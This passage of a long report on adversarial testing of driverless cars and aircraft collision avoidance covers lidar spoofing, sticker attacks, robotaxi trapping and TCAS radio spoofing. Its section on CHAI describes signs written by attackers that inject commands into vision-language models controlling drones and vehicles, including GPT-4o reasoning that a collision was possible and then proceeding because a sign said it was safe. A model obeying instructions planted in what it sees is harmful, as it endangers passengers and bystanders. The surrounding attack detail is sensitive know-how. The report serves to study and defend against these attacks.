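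Retraining on the scenarios helps too, though less on new scenes than on familiar ones. Guo and colleagues used generated collisions to retune the rule-based planner's settings. On the scenes used for tuning, this eliminated failures under mild attack and reduced them by about 43% under stronger attack. On separate scenes, it reduced them by 30% to 37.5%. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a driving model on scenarios from eight routes in each type of traffic and tested it on two others. The model collided in 3.1% of tests after training on ScenGE's scenarios, 4.3% after training on ChatScene's and 21.6% after training on AdvSim's.

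In some respects the search is a stronger opponent than a person. It can restart the same scene thousands of times, place cars at exact positions, and in some versions read the full state of the simulation. Someone who steps towards the kerb on twenty evenings gets only twenty tries, so a failure that takes 10,000 simulated runs to find may be out of their reach. This argument is weaker when the attacker can run the search too. Apollo and CARLA are open-source, and the code for ScenGE and CARS is public.

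A long search is a reasonable substitute for an adversary whose possible actions are all among the search variables, and it may even be a pessimistic one. For example, we can learn a good deal about a hostile driver who controls only the speeds and indicators of two cars by searching over those variables.

### Actions that the search cannot take

The seven options each car has in the shuttle example don't include flashing the headlights, which many drivers do to invite another vehicle to go first. Like the handwritten board about the hospital stop, the flash goes untested even if the simulator can draw it. Adding it as an eighth option would multiply the number of possible sequences by about 25, so engineers have a practical reason to keep the list short.

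Published searches make similar simplifications. In the test with four other cars, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer let only one car act at each step, which reduced the options per step from 2,401 to 28. They acknowledge that this limits the complexity of the failures the search can find. Xiao and colleagues also use one attacker at a time, and every road user in their tests is a vehicle. Kim and colleagues place one other vehicle on the road, travelling in the same direction as the tested car. None of the three searches covers two drivers boxing in the shuttle between them, and the last two could not produce a pedestrian either.

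Engineers can extend the list of attacks. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a short demonstration paper, describes MetAdv, a platform that connects CARLA to control hardware and real vehicles. The platform generates hostile traffic and offers 23 digital attacks, which alter sensor data, and 10 physical ones, such as camouflage patterns on a vehicle's surface. The paper reports no test results, so it shows only that engineers can combine these attacks in one system. Somebody still has to know about an attack before adding it, and a test-aware adversary can read the list and try something else.

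### What realism penalties remove

Most of these generators penalise behaviour that is rare in real traffic. The penalties are useful because a simulated car that jumps sideways through a wall reveals nothing about the system under test, but they also discourage behaviour that is unusual yet possible.

In a feint against the shuttle, car B slows moderately for a second as if to give way, and the shuttle pulls out. B then accelerates hard for two seconds and hits it. The probability model treats this as six independent coincidences, two with probability 0.01 and four with probability 0.001, so the whole run has a probability of about 1 in 15 million billion. Its score is 62.7, against 92.5 for the run with the misleading indicator. The search returns only the run with the highest score, so it would report the indicator and not the feint. For a hostile driver, however, the feint is a single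 plan that takes almost no effort to carry out. The error comes from assuming that disturbances at different moments are independent, which Lee and colleagues state openly.

A realism term can remove many of the collisions a search would otherwise find. When Guo and colleagues steered traffic towards collisions, 87.86% of scenarios ended in one without their feasibility term and 51.43% with it. The share of runs in which a vehicle left the road fell from 1.44% to 0.10%, and the average relative speed at impact fell from 17 metres per second to about 2. Some of the lost collisions were surely impossible, but besides physics, the term enforces traffic rules, which attackers don't have to obey. An earlier filter in the same system removes parked vehicles that don't directly block the tested car, as well as any vehicle outside the drivable area. A survey by Corso and colleagues describes another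 method that penalises simulated drivers for breaking traffic law.

ScenGE has a milder version of the problem. Its language model is told to break rules, but the crash types it draws on come from a survey of ordinary accidents. Thirty licensed drivers rated the resulting scenarios 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility. High plausibility is reassuring in a test of road safety, but an attacker may do best with a scenario no driver would expect.

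Deleting the penalty without replacing it would bring back the unavoidable head-on swerve. For attacks, engineers could replace the probability of an action with an estimate of the money, skill and risk it would require of an attacker. Xiao and colleagues' replay could then discard crashes that no competent driver would have avoided. Unlike a probability penalty, the replay would keep the feint if a careful driver would have waited for B to stop. It would also keep attacks that fool only machines, such as a pattern that hides a truck from a camera, because a human driver would see the truck and brake. The replay would need a model driver that can do more than brake, and the estimates would be partly guesswork, though they would at least be about attackers.

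### When the search finds nothing

The program may search for a month and find no failure, but Lee and colleagues state that searches of this kind generally cannot prove that failures are absent. The rule of three does not apply either, because the search chooses each run based on earlier ones, so the runs are not independent draws from P. The search may have kept refining one kind of near miss and never tried a different failure. The maker needs an argument that the search covered everything it should have before treating the result as evidence of safety.

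Coverage measures are meant to support that argument. The easiest to picture is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball of scenarios that contains no test. Suppose the maker varies only car B's starting distance, from 20 to 60 metres, and tests every 2 metres. No start is more than 1 metre from a tested one, so the dispersion is 1 metre. If moving the start by up to 1 metre never changes the smallest gap by more than 1 metre, and every test left a gap of more than 1 metre, no start in the range leads to a collision. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds however an adversary chooses the start.

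Testing on a grid is hard to extend to more variables. That range took 21 tests, but six variables with 21 values each would take about 86 million. The assumption of smooth change also often fails, because driving software makes yes-or-no decisions. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which Apollo would plan a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 metres apart. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the planner dropped the lane change without warning and the car never reached its destination. A difference of 8 centimetres decided the result, and a coarse grid of tests could easily have missed it.

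Corso and colleagues describe two other measures that are easier to use but provide weaker evidence. Star discrepancy compares the share of tests in each region of the scenario space with that region's share of the volume, and takes the largest difference. It can show that a search has concentrated its tests in one area, but evenly spread tests can still miss a small set of failures. State-space coverage counts the situations that the simulation reached, such as combinations of positions and speeds. Full coverage may be impossible because many combinations may be unreachable, so one proposal is to stop when additional tests no longer increase coverage. However, coverage would also stop increasing if the search were stuck.

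Spreading tests over a single quantity can also hide important differences. Changing into an empty lane and changing into an occupied one are the same manoeuvre, but only the second is dangerous. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, therefore reward a search when it finds new combinations of scene, action and violation. On Apollo, their method found 98.4 distinct violations on average, against 42.4 for the best baseline. This is a better way to look for variety, although the count doesn't show how many violations remain.

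All these measures take the list of variables as given. If the laser aimed at the shuttle's lidar is not on the list, the maker can reach full coverage without simulating it. Code coverage avoids part of this problem because it measures how much of the system's software the tests have run. Kim and colleagues' tests covered 83.63% of the functions in Apollo's planner and 63.22% of its decision outcomes. Apollo sorts traffic into situations such as following a lane or stopping at a sign, and has 80 possible transitions between them. The researchers could test only 30, partly because the simulator's maps lacked markings for yield signs and parking spaces.

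The maker can learn from that finding where to extend the simulator, which it could not have learned from any count of scenarios. But running a piece of code once does not test it on every input. False lidar points can pass through the same planning code as real ones, so the maker could have run every line of the planner and still have no evidence about how it responds to the laser.

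## Which attacks use conditions that simulators leave out?

The laser aimed at the shuttle's lidar resembles a real technique that researchers call lidar spoofing. An attacker shines strong infrared pulses into a lidar's receiver, and the lidar may record those instead of the echoes of its own pulses. A real obstacle then vanishes from the lidar's data, or a false one appears.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a lidar

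Early attacks often failed. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that replaying false signals alone never produced an obstacle in Baidu Apollo's perception software, because a real car returns far more points over a much wider angle than the false signals did. Later attacks worked better, but only on slow or stationary targets at close range.

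*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the attack on a private road. A car with a lidar on its roof drove towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres beside the lane, at speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour. Roadside equipment found the lidar from as far as 110 metres away and kept the laser aimed at it. The researchers tested two recent lidars. One, the AT128, has pulse fingerprinting, which helps a lidar recognise its own light. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at 60 kilometres an hour.

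| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it travels before the brakes engage. On the Livox Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until it was too late to stop. The AT128 result is harder to interpret because, between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the laser. The attack made a large difference between 30 and 50 metres and a smaller one between 10 and 20.

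Fingerprinting is also an example of a defence that an adversary adapted to. Manufacturers introduced it to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but it also blocked most of an earlier attack, which removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinting lidars in the laboratory. Sato and colleagues adapted the attack to use knowledge of when each lidar scans, and removed at least 96%. A maker that had tested its lidar only against the earlier attack would have measured that attack's effect accurately but wrongly concluded that the lidar could resist point removal.

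Low speed should make a vehicle harder to fool, but it did not protect a self-driving vehicle that Sato and colleagues attacked. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the shuttle at 25 kilometres an hour would need only about 3.5 metres to stop. In the test at 20 kilometres an hour, the Livox Horizon attack failed about a quarter of the time between 10 and 20 metres, which might let the shuttle detect an obstacle often enough to stop. The self-driving vehicle used Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, and an older type of lidar. Without the laser, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. With the laser on, it drove into the mock car at about 5 kilometres an hour. In another run, at 15 kilometres an hour, a false wall made it stop and stay there for as long as the attack continued. The test site was too small for a self-driving run at 60 kilometres an hour.

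A vehicle that also relies on cameras or radar may still detect the obstacle. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces sensor attacks through to their consequences, the attack succeeds only if the lidar outweighs the other sensors and the attack continues almost without a break while the target is close.

### Other signals, and what a simulator would need

Attacks on lidar can falsify a vehicle's estimated position as well as the obstacles it detects. Many vehicles estimate their position by matching lidar points against a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes attacks on real ground vehicles that shifted this estimate by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, with all three matching methods tested. The attacks in *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) disturb the lidar's electronics with electromagnetic interference. Against a car moving at under 10 kilometres an hour, they hid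 objects more than 80% of the time, but only from within 4 metres. The attacks in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) use mirrors to redirect the lidar's own pulses, so they need no powered equipment. The mirror tests took place at low speed in clear, dry weather, on one family of lidars.

Each attack requires a different addition to the simulator. To reproduce the laser attack, the simulator has to model how the receiver responds to light from another source, when it can detect light, and which pulse it accepts if several arrive. Manufacturers don't publish the details of pulse fingerprinting, so an outside developer would have to measure them. Mirrors require simulated rays that reflect, because a simulator that ends every ray at the first surface will record the mirror as an ordinary object. Electromagnetic interference requires a model of the sensor's circuits, and traffic simulators normally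 contain nothing similar.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists cameras, lidar and radar among the sensors that researchers have jammed or fed false signals. To show what a bright light does to a camera, a simulator would have to reproduce the glare inside the lens, the saturation of the image sensor and the camera's automatic exposure adjustment.

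Engineers can also edit the sensor data directly, which takes less work than simulating the physics of an attack. They can delete every lidar point within a narrow angle, or add a false wall, and see how the driving software responds. An automated search can include such an edit among its variables, like any other disturbance. But engineers have to know what a real attack does to the data, which they learn from experiments on physical sensors. Before the 2025 road tests, for example, a reasonable engineer might have limited the edit to slow vehicles at short range.

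### Patterns on signs, roads and vehicles

Neural networks that detect objects can react strongly to patterns that mean nothing to a person. Researchers use this to design stickers that make a detector overlook a stop sign (hiding attacks) or posters that make it see a sign where none exists (appearing attacks). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described altered signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition on the road. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) recounts an earlier demonstration in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

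Any modern driving simulator can put a picture on a surface, so simulators don't leave out patterns the way they leave out lasers. *Beyond Crash* (2026) developed its pattern attack partly in the CARLA simulator. The attacker's car drives ahead of the victim's and shows patterns that steer it, turn by turn, to a destination the attacker chooses. The attack worked on 34 of 39 simulated pairs of routes, and the paper also ran it on a small physical car.

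Several things could still keep a maker from finding such an attack in its own tests. The printed colours, the sunlight and the camera's image processing all change how a pattern looks, and the simulator may get any of them wrong. Some tests bypass the cameras and give the planning software a list of objects, so a pattern has no effect. There are also so many possible patterns that a search that varies traffic and weather will never come across a harmful one. Even if a search did produce the hijacking in *Beyond Crash*, it would pass the usual safety check, because both cars obey traffic lights and stop signs and nobody crashes. To catch it, the maker would need a rule that the vehicle must arrive where its passenger asked to go.

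### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A sticker that fools a detector does not necessarily make a car run a stop sign, because the detector's output still goes through tracking, which links detections from one image to the next, and then through planning and control. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how much of a sticker's effect remains after these later steps.

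Researchers put three published attacks on full-size stop signs and filmed them on a real road from 45 to 4 metres away. They ran four detectors on the videos to measure the detection rate for each stretch of road. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator and randomly dropped its stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. No attack caused a violation in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. By the rule of three, 30 runs per attack without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 10%, but the attacks had scored as high as 71% against the detector alone.

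Most of that 71% has little to do with the sticker, because the figure is 66% without any attack. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and beyond 25 metres this old detector detected no stop signs, even when nobody had tampered with them. Another sticker reduced detection between 20 and 25 metres from 80% to 38%. But a car at 30 miles an hour needs about 15 metres to brake, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of images. If the chance of a miss is 9.6% in each image, four misses in a row happen less than once in 10,000 times.

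That calculation assumes that each image is independent, as the simulation did. Consecutive images from a real camera look nearly the same, so a sticker that works in one may well work in the next, and the simulation probably understates the danger. The earlier attacks also failed partly because the attackers had optimised their stickers to fool the detector, without accounting for the rest of the vehicle. When Wang and colleagues designed stickers that took into account the car's braking distance and the sign's apparent size, the violation rate rose by around 70%. An adversary who wants a crash would also optimise for the whole vehicle.

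Their method is also useful to manufacturers. It represents a condition that the simulator could not reproduce faithfully by measuring its effect on a real road and feeding the result into the simulation. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* goes further and argues that security tests need real hardware in a closed loop, because an attack's effect on a component can differ from its effect on the whole system.

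### Stickers on production cars

The test by Wang, Xie and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether published sign attacks work on production cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, giving five functions to attack. The researchers designed stickers with three published methods for hiding signs from detectors, using two publicly available detectors for each method. They then drove past the signs at 5 miles an hour on an empty rooftop car park in the sun.

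Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three attempts, both against stop-sign recognition on the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to detectors the attacker had not seen. The reported rates were also poor predictors of which attack would succeed. The method with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, and one with a reported rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

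Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in how the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still acted as if the sign were there. Because such a car needs only one detection to remember a sign, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If there are five such moments and an attack has an independent 50% chance at each, hiding the sign succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and creating a false one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. Some hiding attacks had reported success rates of 50% to 90%, but these fell to 6.6% or less when the researchers accounted for this memory, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

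The memory probably exists to handle ordinary events, such as a truck briefly blocking the view, but it also makes one kind of attack much harder and the opposite kind much easier. A simulation that tests the detector without the memory would make the first kind look easier than it is and the second kind look harder.

The result is good news about the stickers tested, but the evidence is limited. An attack that fails in all three attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence, so the test is weak evidence about any single combination. The researchers estimate that the test represents at least a third of sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they count all sales of five brands and tested only one model from each of four. On the cars, they tried only attacks that hide a sign. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed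 to show the sign, and did not test whether a car would drive through a junction.

The more important limit is that the attacks did not adapt to the car. The researchers designed each sticker on a public detector and applied it unchanged. Somebody who rented the vulnerable model and tried the same six stop-sign stickers would have learned within an afternoon which two work. From then on, the relevant success rate for that car and that sign would be the 100% recorded for those two stickers, rather than the 6.7% average.

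### Text that a machine reads as a command

The handwritten board that tells the shuttle to turn back is an example of a newer kind of attack, in which a robot's vision-language model follows written instructions that a stranger has put in front of the camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on three tasks: a drone choosing a roof for an emergency landing; the driving system DriveLM answering questions about a scene before choosing an action; and CloudTrack helping a drone find a vehicle that matches a description. They also tested the attack on a small robotic vehicle.

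The attacker in CHAI can query the model and knows the robot's task and the model's standing instructions, but can't see inside the model or touch the robot. A sign with an obvious command often fails. In one example, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go on, but it obeyed when the same word appeared in different colours. CHAI therefore varies both wording and appearance to find a sign that works across many views of a scene, since the attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will see.

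The researchers tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The images for the first three tasks had not been used in the search.

| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, attack | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
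| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the images used in the search, the attack's success rates with GPT-4o were 72.8% for landing, 81.8% for driving and 92.0% for tracking, compared with 66.4%, 54.7% and 92.5% with InternVL. GPT-4o was the easier target on new images. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading ability, which would mean that better models are more vulnerable to this attack. The InternVL figures also include many errors that the model made without the attack's influence. In driving, it chose the attacker's answer a third of the time when no sign was present.

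A sign's wording matters more than its appearance. For landing with GPT-4o, a well-designed sign with poor wording worked 6.3% of the time, good wording in plain black and white worked 25.5% of the time, and signs with both optimised together worked 72.8% of the time. SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs text for one image at a time, also worked 6.3% of the time on landing, though it worked 77% of the time on tracking. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a passer-by might not understand the instructions meant for the robot.

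In the test on the robotic vehicle, a second vehicle blocked the way and the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o's explanations show that it read the sign, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then told the vehicle to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe. The success rates are component-level results, like the early sticker scores, because they come from photographs taken by the vehicle's camera under various conditions and count commands rather than collisions. If the vehicle queried the model ten times while approaching the obstacle, and one stop command were enough to halt it permanently, an 87.8% success rate per query would become about 27% for the whole approach, assuming independent answers. If one command to proceed were enough to cause the crash, the attack would almost always succeed.

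Burbano and colleagues went beyond single answers in one test, using the drone simulator AirSim. Without an attack, the drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When a sign on the debris-covered roof said it was safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs. The test was closed-loop only in a limited sense, because the flight path was the same each time, but the simulator could clearly reproduce the attack.

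A simulator therefore needs little new physics here. It has to render text that stays legible at the camera's resolution and run the actual language model in the loop. Deciding what to write on the signs is harder, but CHAI's search used a version of the cross-entropy method, which also found dangerous traffic for the simulated motorway, so a maker could run a similar search before release. The maker would then have to choose a defence. Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering out text, training models to disregard such signs, or adapting defences that come with a mathematical proof, but they test none of these. A filter that removed all text would also remove useful signs such as "road closed".

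### What people have done to robotaxis

Outside laboratories, people have mostly used simpler methods. The robotaxi company Waymo began offering driverless rides in Denver in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man there has been pulling his car in front of Waymo's vehicles, placing traffic cones around them and throwing eggs at them. The cones stop the vehicles, which treat them as marking an area they must not enter. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports about 30 incidents by early December. Waymo estimated the cost at roughly $2,000, and the district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage. The man's motive is unknown, but *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) notes that his car belongs to a company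 that leases vehicles to drivers for a rival service.

Other incidents are more violent. Tangermann mentions slashed tyres and robotaxis set on fire during riots. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports an arrest in July after a bystander filmed a man attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood. The same month, Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) described an act of vandalism that left a passenger helpless inside the vehicle.

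Burning a car requires no knowledge of how it drives, but the cones exploit a rule in the driving software. The Denver man did not need to discover this trick, because it was already public from protesters who had used cones against driverless cars. The trick is fixed, and it kept working for months.

Driving simulators can already draw traffic cones. To test for attacks that trap a vehicle, they would need a simulated road user who tries to keep the vehicle in place by blocking any way out it finds. The pass rule would also need to limit how long the vehicle may remain stuck. An ordinary search could then uncover some of these cases, as one did when it found that a parked car can trap Apollo near a junction.

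Even once the problem is found, it is hard to fix in the driving software. The vehicle stops for cones and for people in the road to protect road workers and pedestrians. If the maker trains it to push past suspicious cones, it will sometimes push past cones that mark real roadworks. A remote operator who can recognise the trick, or a police officer, may be a better response, but a simulation of the vehicle alone would include neither.

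### Could an attacker do the same harm more simply?

A sceptic can object that criminals are unlikely to use the lasers and stickers studied in this research. Anyone who wants to hurt people in cars can already drop a brick from a bridge, dazzle a driver or remove a stop sign. Human drivers have always faced such acts, and society deals with them through policing and punishment. Drivers don't have to prove that they can withstand sabotage to get a licence.

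The record so far supports much of this objection. The Denver man used cones and eggs, and the other reported attackers used fire or their hands. The lidar attack took a specialised research team, custom equipment and a road with no other traffic. The objection is strongest as an argument about priorities, because a maker with a limited budget would do well to plan for obstruction and vandalism before an automatically aimed laser.

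This argument is weaker when used to claim that driverless vehicles face no additional risk. A human driver boxed in by cones can get out and move them, or drive over them if someone threatening approaches. A robotaxi passenger has no such option, so the incident Barmann described differs from the same attack on an ordinary taxi. Some technical attacks are also harder to notice than a brick. People can't see infrared light, and Burbano and colleagues point out that an attacker could show a misleading sign on a removable display and take the evidence away afterwards. Investigators might then blame the software for a crash that the attacker caused. And unlike a brick, which has to hit each car separately, a trick that works on one vehicle may work on every vehicle with the same software.

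Attacks can also quickly become easier to carry out, so the comparison with bricks depends on when one makes it. Designing a sticker takes expertise, but putting one up takes almost none. Burbano and colleagues have released CHAI's code, and anyone who obtains a working sign needs only a printer to reproduce it.

For a simulated safety record, the objection amounts to saying that s, the share of trips on which somebody interferes, is very small. Crime reports and fleet records are the obvious evidence, but the rate they show can change abruptly when a service reaches a new city. Stumpf reports that Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and one man accounted for about 30 incidents within three months of the company's arrival in Denver.

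## What does aircraft collision avoidance show?

Driverless cars are too new to have a long record of simulated testing followed by attack. Airliners carry an older automated safety system that detects other aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision is close. Engineers judged its successor largely on simulated encounters, and security researchers have used false radio signals to attack the version now in service.

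### TCAS II and ACAS X

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, is the current international standard. It works independently of air traffic control, so it can catch controllers' mistakes as well as pilots'. The equipment sends a radio query to each nearby aircraft, whose transponder replies after a fixed delay of 128 microseconds. The reply contains the aircraft's altitude. TCAS II calculates the distance R from the time ΔT between query and reply:

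R = (c/2) × (ΔT − 128 μs),

where c is the speed of light. If the reply arrives after 140 microseconds, the signal spent 12 of them travelling there and back, so the other aircraft is 1.8 kilometres away.

A traffic advisory warns the crew about a nearby aircraft. If the danger grows, a resolution advisory tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. Pilots must obey it even if it contradicts a controller's instruction. When both aircraft carry the system, they exchange messages so that one doesn't climb into the other.

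TCAS II applies rules with fixed thresholds. Its successor, ACAS X, takes the same inputs and issues the same kinds of advisory, but engineers computed its logic by dynamic programming, which solves a problem with many steps by starting at the end. They described an encounter by a few numbers: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time left until the two are close horizontally, and the advisory in force. They assigned a high cost to a near collision and lower costs to alerts and reversed advisories. Let J(s) be the lowest expected cost from situation s onwards, C(s, a) the immediate cost of advisory a, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that situation s′ comes next. Then

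J(s) = the minimum over a of [C(s, a) + the sum over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)].

J is easy to calculate at the final time step, because the aircraft are either too close or not. A computer works backward from those values, calculating J one step at a time, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation and looks up the advisory that gives the lowest J.

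Suppose a collision avoidance system receives a penalty of 1 for a near collision and 0.01 for an alert, and it must alert now or not at all. If the chance of a near collision is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the expected penalty is lower without the alert (0.005 against 0.011). If the chances are 5% and 0.4%, the expected penalty is lower with the alert (0.014 against 0.05). Engineers can change the penalties to trade needless alerts against collision risk.

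### Millions of simulated encounters

MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared the two systems by running both on large sets of simulated encounters. One set came from a statistical model that the laboratory had fitted to radar recordings from across US airspace. The model describes how aircraft approach each other and how their pilots turn, climb and change speed. The table shows results that Lee and colleagues reproduce from these studies. A near collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

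| Encounter set | Simulated encounters | Near collisions per 10,000, TCAS II | Near collisions per 10,000, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (the radar-based model) | 5.96 million | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

These are rates per encounter, not per flight. If every encounter in the largest set counted equally, there were about 32,800 near collisions with TCAS II and 27,300 with ACAS X. Chance could explain a gap of only a few hundred. On another set, ACAS X also issued 52% fewer alerts and reversed its advice 46% less often. Fewer alerts would normally mean more risk, so reducing both is a strong result. In September 2018, RTCA, a US standards organisation, accepted ACAS X as the next standard.

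### What the stress tests found

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable failure, on ACAS X prototypes during development. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an advisory. The pilots always obeyed advisories, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three. The researchers tested ACAS X alone and also ran it in parallel with TCAS II, looking for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed.

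| Failure sought | Starting situations searched | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS II does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 situations |
| TCAS II fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 situations |

The researchers chose starting situations likely to end badly, and the search then made them worse, so the 18 in 100 is not a failure rate. Several of these failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X told the higher of two aircraft to climb, but by the time its pilot reacted and began to climb, that aircraft was below the other one. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but too late.

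Other failures occurred only when a pilot manoeuvred sharply against the advice before obeying it, turned unusually fast, or suddenly climbed or descended towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely.

In encounters between three aircraft, the search exposed a fault in how they coordinate. The aircraft exchange messages in pairs, so each of the three could receive conflicting instructions from the other two. The system then told all three to hold the same vertical speed, and they converged without gaining any separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which also affected TCAS II, and were working on it.

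The comparison with TCAS II showed a drawback of ACAS X's lower alert rate. ACAS X tends to alert later, which occasionally left too little time to respond when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. Lee and colleagues judged all 28 of these cases to be rare in real operations. They gave their findings to the development team, so the search contributed to the system's design as well as its assessment.

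### False aircraft in the laboratory

TCAS II cannot authenticate the replies it receives. For years its distance measurement provided some protection, because a false reply has to arrive at almost exactly the right moment. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, presented the first working radio attacks on a certified TCAS II unit. Using off-the-shelf radio equipment, they replied to its queries as if they were another aircraft and triggered both traffic and resolution advisories. In a separate attack, they imitated a ground station and switched the unit to a mode that gives no resolution advisories.

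The unit's antennas were inside a shielded enclosure, with no other traffic on the frequency. Outside it, an attacker would have to pick out the right signals among many others, transmit with enough power and know precisely where the target was. The equipment could make a false aircraft appear right beside the target only from within about 4.2 kilometres, which a jet at cruising speed covers in 16 seconds. Resolution advisories took up to 20 seconds to appear, and Longo and colleagues put the chance of success in that time at around 80%. Switching off the advisories was much simpler than triggering false ones.

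On 21 January, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), released an advisory on these weaknesses, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. The agency rates their severity on a ten-point scale and covers their remedies separately.

| Weakness in TCAS II | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False aircraft | 6.1, medium | None available |
| Switching off resolution advisories | 8.2, high | Upgrade to ACAS X, or to a transponder that meets a newer standard |

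CISA considered both vulnerabilities unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory and knew of no public case. Its text describes both attacks as highly complex, but its severity score for the attack that switches off the advisories assumes low complexity, which fits the laboratory results better.

### The alerts near Washington

Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington began receiving collision warnings about an aircraft that nobody could see. The warnings affected at least a dozen flights, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said no other aircraft were in the area (The Washington Times, 2025). FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025) quotes one crew telling controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us".

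The best official evidence points to counter-drone equipment as the source of the alerts. In a letter of 14 April, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) wrote that the FAA's analysis of radio signals had traced the alerts to a Secret Service system at a nearby military site. They reported ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings, and said that the Secret Service had operated the system outside limits agreed with the FAA. Fortune (2025) reported Senator Ted Cruz's account that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses, despite an FAA warning.

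The Secret Service told FLYING that it had conducted no drone system testing in the region that day. This does not rule out that it used such a system for another purpose, which the House members asked about in their letter. *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, February 2026) still attributed the alerts to Secret Service and Navy testing, citing the FAA and Cruz.

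Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, reconstructed the events from air traffic recordings and 110 automatic messages broadcast by the affected aircraft. Aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, showed the same anomaly for three hours, which makes an equipment fault implausible. All but four messages put the intruder at 2,300 feet. No stationary object could match all the reported distances, so a real intruder would have had to keep moving alongside one airliner after another, unseen in good visibility. They concluded that a transmitter on the ground had probably sent replies with a false distance. They then built a device that, in a shielded enclosure, made a false aircraft appear 1.9 kilometres closer than the transmitter was.

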